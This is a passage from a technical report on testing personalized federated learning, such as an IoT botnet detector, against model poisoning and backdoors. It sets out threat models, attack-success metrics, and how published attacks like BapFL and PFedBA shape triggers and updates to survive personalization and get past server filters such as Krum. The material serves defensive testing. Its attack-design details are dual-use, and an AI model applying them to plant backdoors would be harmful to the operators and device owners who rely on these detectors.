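| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 67% | 15% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 (0.01%) | 100 | 1% | 1% |

Suppose one system has one hostile client among 100, and another has 1,000 among a million but samples ten times as many clients per training round. Hostile clients appear in about as many rounds in both systems, but each one has ten times as much weight in the smaller system. A test that reports only the percentage of hostile clients, or only how often they appear, therefore doesn't fully measure the attacker's influence.

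Some filters rely on an honest majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) states the usual condition, that fewer than half of the participating clients are malicious. When the server selects only some clients for each round, the condition has to hold among the selected clients as well as across the whole population. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random and 20 of the 100 are malicious, malicious clients fill at least half of the ten places in about one round in 40. With 30 malicious clients, this happens in about one round in seven.

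Fixing the number of attackers per round in an experiment can imply far more compromised devices than it appears to. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients for a 99% chance that at least four are among the ten selected. The exact figure is 69 if the server never picks a client twice in the same round.

Hostile clients may also collude, usually by exchanging data and submitting nearly identical updates designed to look honest. A firewall might detect this communication, and the attack fails if clients go offline at the wrong moment. Mouri and colleagues argue that attackers don't need to communicate, because malware can give every infected device the same objective and each device can then compute its own harmful update from local information. Their attack, which works this way, outperformed six existing ones. A low chance of coordination is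 therefore a poor reason to assume few attackers, and a test should include hostile clients that share a goal but never communicate.

### How many hostile clients to assume

The shares that researchers assume differ by a factor of several thousand.

| Source | Hostile share of clients | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Up to 0.01% with full control, 0.1% data-only | Cost of breaking into phones at scale |
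| Mozaffari and colleagues | Under 1% compromised, or over 10% false | The ranges used in two lines of research |
| Chen and colleagues | 1–10% | A small attacker under random selection |
| Mouri and colleagues | About 20% | What earlier attacks typically needed |
| Han and colleagues | Up to 50% | The most their defence is meant to handle |

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that compromising a large share of clients is unrealistic in production systems. A quarter of the clients of Google's phone keyboard would be about 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent an undetected botnet, or build a new one. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords. An insider who could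 reach a tenth of the clients would probably control the server as well.

Their experiments support part of the argument. When 1% of clients were hostile and the server used a simple filter, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings. But without a filter, even the tiny shares of hostile clients they consider realistic could do damage. An attacker with full control of 0.01% of clients cut accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%.

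The limits also assume large populations. In a system of 100 devices, one hostile client is 1% of the clients, a hundred times the limit for full control. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that systems of that size belong to organizations such as banks and hospitals, whose contracts and professional maintenance make such attacks unlikely. A building with 100 cameras is just as small a system, but its devices may be no better maintained than those in a private home.

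Botnet counts give some idea of how many edge devices attackers control. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put that botnet at over 10 million uncertified Android devices, which carried the malware before anyone bought them. A day later, ThaiCERT's *"BADBOX 2.0" Malware Found Pre-Installed in Android-Based IoT Devices* (2025) reported over one million, so the counts are rough. The notice adds that the malware survives a factory reset. If there are around 20 billion connected devices, even Google's figure is only 0.05% of them. On average, then, the evidence fits the low estimates of the share of devices that are compromised.

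But infections are concentrated in particular products. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that Google traced a backdoor in those devices' firmware to a single manufacturer. An earlier BadBox count from SecurityWeek covered 190,000 devices, mainly one brand's televisions and another's phones. The JDY botnet has only about 1,500 devices, but according to ITPro's *Security experts sound alarm over 'expanded' China-linked botnet*, its operators look for specific models with known flaws. If all the clients in a federated system run the same flawed firmware, its share of hostile clients could approach 100% while the worldwide average stays below 0.1%.

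Cameras are a particular concern. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) covers a year of malware traffic that the security company Zscaler blocked for its customers. Routers and cameras attracted over 93% of the attacks on identifiable device types, and gateways came third. Because these attacks were blocked, they indicate which devices attackers target, not how many they control. A home router does not reliably protect the devices behind it. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) describes how the Kimwolf botnet entered home networks through already compromised devices and reached others from there.

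None of these reports describes an attack on federated learning. The operators used the devices they controlled to flood websites with traffic, commit advertising fraud or scan for further targets. This supports the view that attackers find these uses more profitable than poisoning a model.

A botnet detector is a special case, however, because it threatens the income of the botnet's operators. They have a reason to keep it from detecting the botnet, and they may already control some of the detector's clients. Attackers without a botnet can rent one, since the groups behind Kimwolf and three other botnets sold access to their devices. Control of a botnet can also change suddenly. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot indicating that they had broken into the control panel of BadBox 2.0.

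Operators should test what happens when the largest set of clients that share firmware turns hostile, rather than base the number of hostile clients on an average infection rate. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are cameras of the same model, and there is a 5% chance that a flaw lets an attacker take over all of them. The expected number of hostile clients is one, but the actual number will be either 0 or 20, so a test with one hostile client wouldn't represent this attack. That test is still worth running, because a malicious owner needs only one device.

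### Threat models for four deployments

The sizes in the table are examples, which an operator should replace with its own figures.

| | Home cameras | Wearables | Factory sensors | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 50,000 cameras | 1,000,000 wristbands | 40 gateways in five firms | 10,000 cars |
| Selected per round | 100 | 100 | All | 50 |
| Main goals | Backdoor | Learning private data, untargeted poisoning | Sabotage for competitive gain, learning private data | Evasion, backdoor |
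| Control | Full | Full over false clients | Full | Full over one car, data-only over others |
| Knowledge | Common model and filter | Common model, little real data | Common model, filter and real factory data | One car's complete model |
| Hostile clients | 2,500 of one model | 1,000 Sybils | 8, all in one firm | 1 opened car and 100 with poisoned data |
| Cooperation | Shared malware, no communication | Complete | Complete within the firm | One attacker plans everything |
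| Rounds with a hostile client | 99% | 9.5% | 100% | 40% |
| Curious parties | Server | Server | Server and rival firms | Server |

In the home camera scenario, malware exploits a flaw in a camera model that makes up a tenth of the fleet, and compromises half of those units before the maker can patch them. Hostile clients are then 5% of the fleet but 50% of the cameras of that model. The maker needs to test a backdoor designed to survive personalization, with all hostile clients drawn from that camera model, and measure the attack success rate separately for each camera model, because a fleet-wide average could hide a backdoor that works on only a tenth of the fleet. If the server groups similar clients, the test has to include the grouping. The maker should also check whether the backdoor remains after the patch, since removing malware from a camera does not remove a backdoor from the trained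 models that other cameras have already received.

Wearables hold health data, so the most likely problem is leakage to the server, and the first test should measure how much a single update reveals about the wearer. The number of hostile clients depends mainly on enrolment, because an attacker can run many emulated phones on one machine, as Mozaffari and colleagues point out. If a wristband trains through an app on its owner's phone, the operator can try to register 1,000 false wristbands and use the number the server accepts in a poisoning test. If the server rejects nearly all of them, the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for phones are a reasonable starting point. With a million clients, their limit for attacks that only poison data is 1,000 real wristbands.

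Factory gateways take part in every round, so random selection offers no protection. One contractor with access to a firm's eight gateways would control a fifth of all clients. The attacker may also be the firm itself, seeking an advantage over its partners. A test should therefore make all eight gateways hostile at once and compare each firm's accuracy with what it would get by training alone. A firm that loses accuracy by taking part has no reason to stay. The partners also need to test what their updates reveal to one another and confirm that different organizations run any servers that are supposed to be independent. Outside attacks are also possible. Help Net Security reports that manufacturing was one of the two industries that drew most of the malware attacks, and that one chemical company faced repeated attempts with the same set of exploits.

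Vehicles are exposed to anyone who can alter what their cameras see. A pattern on a poster beside a busy road could enter the training data of 100 cars without the attacker touching any of them. Whether this plants a backdoor depends on how the cars label their records, so the test has to use the real labelling process. The attacker can prepare the pattern on a car it owns, even one that no longer takes part in training, because Xiong and colleagues allow the attacker to be a former client. The computer from a scrapped car would be enough. The manufacturer should therefore test whether inputs designed to fool an old model also fool current ones, and repeat the test each time it retires a version. To cover a flaw in the cars' own software, it should also run a test in which the attacker controls every car in a product line, as with the home cameras.

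## Checking whether personalization blocks a simple backdoor

The simplest backdoor attack needs one hostile client and no change to its software. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the client's training records, labels them falsely, and lets the client train and upload as usual. The belief that personalization stops this attack comes from a large set of experiments in 2023. They found that some methods protect strongly against it, but this protection depends on conditions that a botnet detector may not meet.

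### Measuring how far a backdoor spreads

The test compares two training runs that differ only in the attack:

1. Train the system with honest clients only, and keep every client's personalized model.
2. Train it again with the same division of data, the same random seed and the same schedule of selected clients, but with one client poisoned.
3. Run each honest client's personalized model from both runs on that client's test records, first as they are and then with the trigger added.
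4. Compare the two runs client by client.
5. Repeat with other seeds and other hostile clients.

Let $f_i$ be the personalized model of client $i$, $D_i$ its test records, and $D_i'$ those test records that do not already belong to the attacker's target class $t$. If $T(x)$ is the record $x$ with the trigger added, clean accuracy $A_i$ and attack success rate $S_i$ are

$$A_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i} \mathbb{1}[f_i(x)=y], \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{|D_i'|}\sum_{x\in D_i'} \mathbb{1}[f_i(T(x))=t].$$

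The effect of the backdoor on client $i$ is $S_i - S_i^0$, where $S_i^0$ is the success rate in the run without an attacker. For the botnet detector, the target class is ordinary traffic, so $D_i'$ contains only botnet records. If the detector trained without an attacker already misses 4% of them, a success rate of 5% means the backdoor added only one percentage point.

Published attack success rates are hard to compare without the rate measured when there is no attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, Lyu and colleagues measured a success rate of about 10% with no attack, probably because their test includes pictures of the target class, which are a tenth of the set. A simple attack raised the rate to 49.6% for local fine-tuning and 29.1% for FedRep, so it added about 39 and 19 points. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports rates below 1% on handwritten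 digits when a server filter stopped the attack, so its baseline must be close to zero. A rate of 14% would therefore indicate a working backdoor in *BapFL*'s experiment, but would mean little in the Fashion-MNIST one.

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which tests an ordinary shared classifier, a backdoor reached 54.71% success against a background rate of 0.42%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.80 points. Attack success was still rising when training ended after 50 rounds. A test should therefore measure it at several points in training, including the round at which the operator would stop.

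### Looking behind the average

Suppose a backdoor works 95% of the time on ten thermostats and 2% of the time on the other 90 devices. The average success rate is 11.3%, which makes the attack look weak even though the thermostats have almost no protection left.

Real differences between clients can be nearly as large. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* ranks clients by how badly a coordinated attack affected them. On handwritten characters, the attack success rate was 98.49% among the worst-hit 1% of clients and 31.60% among the least affected half. The average over all clients works out at about 47%, which hides this gap. The worst-hit clients were those whose mix of classes most resembled the attackers' data, so if the hostile client is a camera, the other cameras are the first place to look for the backdoor.

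Some clients will also appear on a list of the worst ones by chance. For a client with 20 test records and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate can easily be off by 22 points in either direction. Clients in the unattacked run should therefore be ranked the same way, and a client counts as badly affected only if it stays near the top across several seeds.

Under Ditto or FedRep, the operator needs a simulation or a set of test devices to run this test. The result shows how exposed a design is to a trigger the operator chose. It cannot show that a deployed model is free of backdoors, because a real attacker will use a different trigger.

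### The experiments behind the belief

Qin and colleagues ran 600 experiments with six personalization methods and four attacks that alter only the training data. Local fine-tuning, Ditto, pFedMe and FedEM share the whole model, while FedBN and FedRep keep some layers private. FedEM gives each client its own mixture of several common models. The triggers were a small patch, a faint picture blended over the whole image, a wave pattern, and unusual images with a false label, such as one airline's planes.

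The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.5, and FEMNIST among 200 clients, each holding one person's handwriting. A single hostile client took part in every tenth round. The server selected a tenth of the clients each round, so random selection would have picked the hostile client just as often on average. On CIFAR-10, only 0.55% of all training images carried the trigger.

That was enough to defeat most methods that share the full model. With ResNet-18, a fairly large image network, the blended-picture attack succeeded 97.5% of the time under plain averaging and 95.6% under Ditto. On a small network with two convolutional layers, both rates were close to 77%. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of the experiments.

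pFedMe looked safer at first. Its common model changes less often during local training, which gives the attacker fewer chances to insert the trigger. When clients trained for six local passes instead of three, the attack's success rose by 15%, so the apparent protection came partly from a training setting.

FedRep did much better than any of these. It kept the success rate of the blended-picture attack below 20% and those of the other three attacks below 10%, without losing clean accuracy. FedBN came second on CIFAR-10, keeping all four attacks below 20% on ResNet-18. Qin and colleagues concluded that more personalization brings more protection, and suggested that practitioners use partial model-sharing for both accuracy and security.

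### Why a private classifier can ignore a trigger

The shared layers under FedRep learned the trigger. Qin and colleagues plotted the features that these layers computed for images from the hostile client and four honest ones, and most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. However, the honest clients' classifiers did not link this cluster to the target class.

A model with one extra feature makes the mechanism concrete. Suppose the shared layers of the botnet detector compute a number $\phi$ that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the classifier adds $w\phi$ to its score for "ordinary traffic". The hostile client's training makes $w$ large. On any record, the slope of the usual classification loss with respect to $w$ is

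$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,\phi,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to "ordinary", and $y$ is 1 for ordinary traffic and 0 for botnet traffic. On clean records $\phi$ is 0, so the slope is 0 and $w$ does not change.

Under FedRep, the thermostat's own $w$ starts near zero and stays there, so the trigger does nothing. Under full model-sharing, the thermostat receives the attacker's large $w$, and training on clean records doesn't reduce it. This is consistent with a result from Qin and colleagues, who fine-tuned the small network for up to 50 passes through the local data and found that attack success stayed the same. They suggest another possible cause, that each client has too few clean records.

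Ditto offers limited protection for the same reason. In the earlier traffic-level example, the thermostat's own data limited how far it followed the common model. Here, its data doesn't affect $w$, so with enough training, the penalty moves $w$ all the way to the attacker's value for any λ above zero. Qin and colleagues found that lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced attack success only slightly and made training much slower.

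### Resetting the classifier

If the link between trigger and target class sits in the classifier, replacing the classifier should remove it. Qin and colleagues based a defence, Simple-Tuning, on this idea. After federated training, each client resets its classifier to random values and retrains it on local data, while the other layers stay fixed. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 for models trained with plain averaging. The middle column is for clients that retrain the classifier without resetting it.

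| Network and trigger | Before | Retrained only | Reset and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, patch | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, blended picture | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small network, patch | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small network, blended picture | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

The reset accounts for nearly all of the difference. Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3 points in these four cases, and training a single layer for ten passes takes far less computation than retraining the whole network. The reset worked about as well on Ditto's models, though clean accuracy on the small network fell by about a point with the patch.

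The ResNet-18 results also show a limit of this explanation. A fresh classifier trained only on clean images cannot have learned the trigger, yet the attack still worked 39 to 47% of the time, far above any plausible baseline in a ten-class task. For many triggered images, the features that the shared layers pass to the classifier must therefore already resemble those of the target class.

This makes the reset useful for diagnosis as well as defence. An operator who finds a backdoor in a test run can reset the classifiers on clean records and measure the attack's success rate again. If the rate falls to the baseline, the classifiers held the backdoor. If it stays high, the shared layers hold at least part of the backdoor, and keeping the classifiers private will not be enough to block it.

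### Private normalization layers

FedBN needs a different explanation because its clients share the classifier. Qin and colleagues propose that uneven data makes each client's normalization layers scale the signals inside the network differently, so a trigger that activates certain neurons on the attacker's device fails to activate them elsewhere. If so, the protection should shrink when all clients have similar data. On evenly divided data, attacks did succeed more often, and FedBN gave no protection with ResNet-18.

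Normalization layers contain running averages of the data and a learned scale and shift. Keeping only the scale and shift private protected clients even better than full FedBN, but when they kept only the running averages private, the blended-picture attack reached a 90% success rate on ResNet-18. An operator therefore needs to know which of these values the software keeps on the device.

Later tests were less favourable, even on uneven data. Ye and colleagues describe FedBN's defence as negligible on three image datasets. Lyu and colleagues measured 49.5% attack success against FedBN on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 49.6% against fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues also used much stronger attackers than Qin and colleagues did. Two of the five participants in every round were hostile, so they supplied about 40% of the updates, whereas the hostile client's share in Qin and colleagues' experiments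 averaged 1%. FedBN may slow a rare attacker on uneven data, but those conditions are too narrow to rely on.

### Testing the argument step by step

The case for private classifiers has held up better. The argument is that an attacker cannot change another client's classifier, which trains only on its owner's clean records. The classifier therefore never learns to link the trigger to the target class, so the trigger has no effect.

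The claim about access holds under FedRep by design, but the claim about clean records may fail for a botnet detector, whose training records could already contain malware traffic. The claim about clean records needs a separate test, because laboratory experiments give honest clients clean data.

There is good evidence that honest classifiers do not learn the link. Ye and colleagues tested a data-only attack on handwritten digits, and it succeeded only 14.36% of the time even when hostile clients supplied 40% of the updates. Their system used FedPer, which resembles FedRep but trains both parts of the model together. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate to 11.80%, and Simple-Tuning lowered it to 5.05%.

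The conclusion still doesn't follow. A classifier responds to features, not to the trigger itself. Let $\phi(x)$ now be the whole list of features that the shared layers compute, and let $h_{i,c}$ be the weights with which client $i$ scores class $c$. The backdoor works on that client whenever

$$h_{i,t}\cdot\phi(T(x)) > h_{i,c}\cdot\phi(T(x)) \quad \text{for every other class } c.$$

Clean training teaches the classifier to assign genuine members of the target class to that class. If the poisoned shared layers give triggered records the same features as those members, an accurate classifier will also assign the triggered records to the target class, even if it has never seen the trigger. Attacks built for personalized systems try to make these features match.

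A simple attack succeeds on other clients only by luck, because the attacker trains the shared layers with its own classifier. Ye and colleagues attribute the protection to differences between clients' classifiers, so it should weaken as the classifiers become more alike. They tested this with an older attack that enlarges the hostile updates. On digit images, its success rate rose from 37.15% at α = 0.5 to 55.10% at α = 3, where clients' data is more similar. On CIFAR-10, sharing six instead of seven layers of an 11-layer network cut the success of the simpler attacks by over 40% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1%.

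Some of the measured protection may also come from a weakness that Lin and colleagues found in FedRep, whose classifiers may never predict a class that is missing from their owner's data. With ten classes and α = 0.5, for any given class, nearly a quarter of clients have less than 1% of their records in that class. These clients resist a backdoor aimed at that class because their classifiers can barely recognize the class. This would not help the botnet detector, because its attacker wants traffic classified as ordinary, and every device has enough ordinary traffic for its classifier to have learned to recognize it.

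### The aircraft-engine experiment

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tests a case much closer to the botnet detector. Four operators train a model that reads engine sensors, predicts how many flight cycles remain, and warns when failure is near. The data comes from a NASA simulation, with 50 engines per operator. Two operators' engines develop one kind of fault, and the others' develop two kinds.

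The clients share the main network and keep two small output layers private, one for the remaining life and one for the warning. In every round, one hostile operator trains on records that pair an unusually cold temperature reading with the label "healthy". The attack succeeds when this reading makes the model classify an engine close to failure as "not faulty".

With plain averaging and a single shared model, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time. The error in predicted engine life was 16.86 cycles with the attack and 16.59 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The F1 score for the failure warning fell from 0.891 on clean records to 0.093 on records with the trigger. F1 accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

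Private output layers did not protect the honest operators. Over five runs, the attack succeeded 63.3% of the time on their models and 61.6% on the attacker's own. Only the attacker's output layer had trained on the trigger, so a backdoor that depended on the output layer should have worked much better on the attacker's model. The similar rates suggest that the backdoor is in the shared layers, although five runs might not reveal a gap of several points.

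The average attack success rate of 63.3% is lower than under plain averaging, but this isn't a reliable partial defence. Rates for the honest operators ranged from 14.1% to 100% across the runs. The 14.1% run used the model from round 11, and the 100% run used the one from round 45. Mitra and colleagues conclude that some runs stopped before the poison had built up. Measuring attack success after every round would show whether they are right.

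The study doesn't report how often the trigger succeeds on a model trained without an attacker. This baseline matters because the trigger, a cold reading, uses a sensor that already carries information about engine health, so it might sometimes succeed even on a clean model. A run with a server filter, described below, provides a rough substitute. The success rate in that run fell to 2.8%, so the trigger alone cannot account for much of the 63.3%.

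Several differences could explain why private classifiers protected clients in the image experiments but not here:

- The attacker supplied about a quarter of all updates, compared with an average of 1% in the experiments of Qin and colleagues.
- The target class, "not faulty", was common in every operator's data.
- With only two classes and related engines, the private output layers probably resembled one another. A method that groups similar clients put all four operators in one group.

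No experiment has separated these causes. The attacker's share clearly matters under plain averaging, where attack success fell from 94.9% to 45.8% when Mitra and colleagues used six operators instead of four. The botnet detector has a hundred clients, so one compromised camera would have far less influence than one airline in that study. But the other two risks still apply, since every device has ordinary traffic in its data and devices of the same type learn similar classifiers. A test on an image dataset with a rare target class would not measure either risk.

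### Filtering only the shared layers

The poison spread through the shared layers, so Mitra and colleagues filtered only those layers. They used Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. The table shows average attack success over five runs in each setting. For the personalized systems, it gives the honest operators' results.

| Setting | Plain averaging | Private output layers | Private output layers and filter |
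|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 94.9% | 63.3% | 2.8% |
| Six operators | 45.8% | – | 4.2% |
| Four operators, more varied flight conditions | 99.9% | – | 14.7% |

The filter increased the error in predicted engine life from 15.79 to 17.63 cycles in the main setting. Krum discards three of the four updates in every round, so the shared layers learn from less data. Because of the two empty cells, the evidence that private layers alone fail to block the backdoor comes from five runs with four operators, though the evidence for the filter is broader.

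In other systems, the damage that remains after such filtering depends on how much honest clients' updates to the shared layers differ, according to the theory in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026). Private classifiers can increase or reduce these differences, so an operator should measure them in the run without an attacker before choosing a filter. The aircraft attacker also did not try to imitate honest updates, and Mitra and colleagues do not claim that their defence would stop an attacker that did.

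## Testing against backdoors designed to survive personalization

Since 2022, researchers have designed backdoor attacks that survive personalization more reliably, and some succeed on nearly every client. A system that has passed a test with a simple backdoor may still fail against these attacks.

To measure what such an attack has to overcome, Fan and colleagues attacked FedRep on CIFAR-10 with Neurotoxin, an older method that hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes. The attack succeeded 28.41% of the time. They then froze the shared layers and trained the private classifiers for 15 steps on a mix of clean and triggered images. The success rate rose to 98.72%, which suggests that the shared layers already held the backdoor but the classifiers had not responded to it.

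As a control, they retrained the classifiers of models that nobody had attacked, and the attack success rate stayed at 10.52%. But the paper describes this control in two ways. One passage states that the retraining used only clean images. If so, the control cannot rule out that the classifiers in the main test learned the trigger during the 15 steps.

Under Ditto, the backdoor has to pass from the common model to the personalized models. Neurotoxin succeeded 95.02% of the time on the common model and 69.00% of the time on the personalized models. Without the penalty that keeps the personalized models close to the common model, it succeeded on them only 10.20% of the time.

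### Poisoning only the shared layers

Ye and colleagues attribute the mismatch between classifiers to differences in clients' data and to the attacker's poisoned records, which pull its classifier even further from everyone else's. Their attack, BapFL, addresses both causes. The hostile client first trains its whole model on clean records, as an honest client would. It then holds the classifier fixed and changes only the shared layers, so that triggered records get features that the classifier assigns to the target class. While changing these layers, it adds random noise to the classifier so that the features work with many slightly different classifiers.

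Suppose the attacker's classifier scores triggered botnet traffic 1 point higher as "ordinary" than as "botnet", but this lead can be up to 3 points smaller on honest devices. Many honest devices will then still flag the traffic. If the attacker trains with noise of that size, training continues until the lead is about 3 points, and the backdoor then works on nearly all honest devices.

BapFL requires full control because it changes the training procedure as well as the data. It succeeded 94.21% of the time on handwritten digits, compared with 14.36% for a data-only attack. Its success rate was 80.93% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.89% on CIFAR-10. Of six defences, only Multi-Krum, a server filter that averages the updates closest to one another, was effective. A version of BapFL that limited how far its model moved from the common one still succeeded 70.60% of the time against this filter.

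In the tests that produced these results, hostile clients supplied about 40% of the updates. When Fan and colleagues ran BapFL against FedRep on CIFAR-10 with ten hostile clients among 100, it succeeded only 22.79% of the time after clients had reset and retrained their classifiers. Ye and colleagues had not found the same reset effective. The smaller share of hostile updates is a likely reason for the difference, though the two tests also used different personalization methods. BapFL may therefore be a greater threat to a group of factory gateways than to a hundred household devices of which one or two are hostile.

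A private classifier does not block a backdoor when the server uses a hypernetwork to generate each client's whole model. HNTroj, an attack by Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022), targets these hypernetworks. Compromised clients agree on one backdoored model and send the server updates that pull the hypernetwork's output towards it. Because all clients' models come from the same hypernetwork, the backdoor can reach devices that the attacker did not compromise. The attack needs full control of several cooperating clients.

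DCInject (2026) instead changes the trigger by working in the frequency domain, where an image is a sum of patterns ranging from uniform brightness to fine detail. Changing one pattern affects the whole image, while a patch affects only one spot. The idea does not carry over directly to the botnet detector because its 115 traffic numbers, unlike pixels, have no natural order.

### Shaping the trigger to fit honest training

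PFedBA, an attack by Lyu and colleagues, also uses an optimizer to choose its trigger. The attacker controls several clients, pools their data and searches for a trigger that makes learning the backdoor resemble learning the ordinary task. The attacker does not need to know anything about the honest clients' data or the server's filter.

Training changes a model according to the gradient of the loss, which lists how strongly the loss reacts to each parameter. PFedBA compares the gradient for a triggered record with the false label to the gradient for the same record without the trigger and with its true label. It then adjusts the trigger to bring the two as close together as possible. If $T_\Delta(x)$ is the record $x$ with trigger $\Delta$, $y$ its true class, $t$ the target class and $w$ the current model, the objective is

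$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \big\lVert \nabla_w L(T_\Delta(x),\,t) - \nabla_w L(x,\,y) \big\rVert_2 .$$

A model with two parameters shows why optimizing the trigger could help the backdoor survive. Suppose the gradient for clean records is (2, 0). For a plain trigger, the gradient might be (0, 2), so a step of honest training leaves the backdoor unchanged. For an optimized trigger, it might be (1.5, 0.5). Its dot product with the clean gradient is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3, so an honest step of size 0.1 lowers the backdoor's loss by about 0.3, strengthening the backdoor even though the client trains only on its own clean data. This works only to the extent that the honest client's gradients resemble those on the attacker's data, which is less certain when data differs between clients.

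In the first attacked round, PFedBA also freezes the common model, which is still clean, and searches for a trigger that this model already tends to assign to the target class. The hostile clients then have to change their models less, so their updates look more like honest ones. On Fashion-MNIST, in six of eight full model-sharing methods, models trained with a plain attack were about twice as far from the clean common model as PFedBA's models were.

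Lyu and colleagues removed each part in turn, and the results only partly support the explanation that honest training reinforces the trigger. The table gives attack success on Fashion-MNIST.

| System | Complete attack | Without matching gradients | Without the first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRep | 93.3% | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| FedRep with Multi-Krum | 91.9% | 22.6% | 91.3% |
| pFedMe | 98.8% | 98.6% | 23.9% |

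Under FedRep, matching the gradients mainly helped the backdoor get past the filter, while under pFedMe the first search accounted for most of the attack's effect. Measuring the backdoor on an honest client before and after local training would test more directly whether that training strengthens it.

### Results on botnet traffic

Lyu and colleagues' results on the N-BaIoT data are the most relevant to the botnet detector. Ten of the 100 clients were hostile, and a quarter of the hostile clients' records carried the trigger. Each round included one hostile client on average. In the plain attack, the hostile clients trained independently on poisoned records and uploaded the result. The table shows attack success on honest clients' personalized models without a defence.

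| Method | No attack | Plain attack | PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning after plain averaging | 5.2% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning after FedProx | 4.4% | 94.2% | 100% |
| SCAFFOLD | 1.6% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Per-FedAvg, first-order version | 12.1% | 75.7% | 93.7% |
| Per-FedAvg, Hessian-free version | 14.0% | 53.3% | 82.7% |
| pFedMe | 12.7% | 74.2% | 99.5% |
| Ditto | 5.2% | 95.9% | 100% |
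| FedBN | 2.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
| FedRep | 10.0% | 61.0% | 100% |
| FedALA | 2.6% | 89.9% | 100% |

FedProx and SCAFFOLD are variants of plain averaging that limit or correct drift during local training. The two versions of Per-FedAvg approximate the same calculation in different ways. PFedBA changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points under any method.

The apparent protection from Per-FedAvg and pFedMe in the table may come from a training setting. In the three cases that show it, Lyu and colleagues set the local learning rate to a tenth of the value for the other methods, and hostile clients that train more slowly also plant a backdoor more slowly. The number of local passes may similarly explain the apparent protection in the earlier pFedMe experiments.

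### Why a plain attack did so well

The plain attack's success is more surprising than PFedBA's. Its success rate was 93.0% against FedBN and 61.0% against FedRep, whereas Qin and colleagues found that both methods kept such attacks below 20% on image data. Compared with the rates without an attack, it raised the rate by about 91 percentage points for FedBN and 51 for FedRep.

The number of attackers is the most obvious difference, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Hostile clients supplied about 10% of the updates in the N-BaIoT test, compared with an average of 1% in the experiments of Qin and colleagues. Yet when Lyu and colleagues used the same number of attackers and the same α of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, the plain attack added only 19 points against FedRep.

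More uneven data does not explain the gap either. The N-BaIoT split was more uneven than the 2023 split, which used α = 0.5. If differences between clients' classifiers provide the protection, FedRep should have done better on N-BaIoT, but it did worse.

The trigger and the type of data are better candidates. The N-BaIoT trigger overwrites 23 of the 115 numbers in a record, or 20%. The trigger covers about 13% of the image on Fashion-MNIST and about 6% on CIFAR-10. Trigger size alone cannot be decisive, though, because the plain attack reached 59.8% against FedRep on CIFAR-10 with the smallest of the three. The networks also differ, since the botnet detector has four fully connected layers and the image models use convolutional layers. No experiment varied these factors separately.

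Similar tests can produce very different results. Lyu et al. and Fan et al. both ran Neurotoxin against FedRep on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and 100 clients, ten of them hostile, and selected ten clients per round. Lyu et al. trained for 200 rounds and measured 55.9% attack success, while Fan et al. trained for 1,000 rounds and measured 28.41%. The triggers and other training settings also differed. An operator therefore cannot estimate the risk to a system from a published test just because the test has the same share of attackers.

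PFedBA's 100% attack success rate against FedRep raises another question. With a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.1 for each of the 11 classes, about 63% of clients have less than 1% of their records in any given class. FedRep's classifiers tend to ignore classes missing from their client's data, so many of them should have been hard to make predict the target class, but the attack worked on all of them.

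One possible reason a backdoor survives personalization is that every client starts from the same random classifier. The weights for features that clean records never activate then stay the same on all devices, including the attacker's, so the attacker can train the shared layers to produce a strong signal on those features. An operator can check this by repeating the test with a different random starting classifier on each client.

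### Checking that the private layers exist

Lyu and colleagues describe the botnet detector as a four-layer fully connected network and mention no batch normalization. If the network had none, FedBN had no layers to keep local, and its results should match those of fine-tuning.

On N-BaIoT, the attack success rates for FedBN and fine-tuning differed by at most 0.3 points for five of the six attacks. Clean accuracy differed by about two points in most runs, so the two methods did not give identical results throughout.

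The CIFAR-10 results give more cause for doubt. The researchers used ResNet, which normally contains batch-normalization layers. But in five of seven runs, including the one without an attack, FedBN and fine-tuning have the same clean accuracy and attack success to the last decimal. Two methods that kept different parameters private would be very unlikely to agree so often. Their results are also nearly identical on Fashion-MNIST, where the researchers used LeNet, which usually has no batch-normalization layers. The 49.5% attack success against FedBN on Fashion-MNIST is therefore weak evidence that private normalization fails as a defense.

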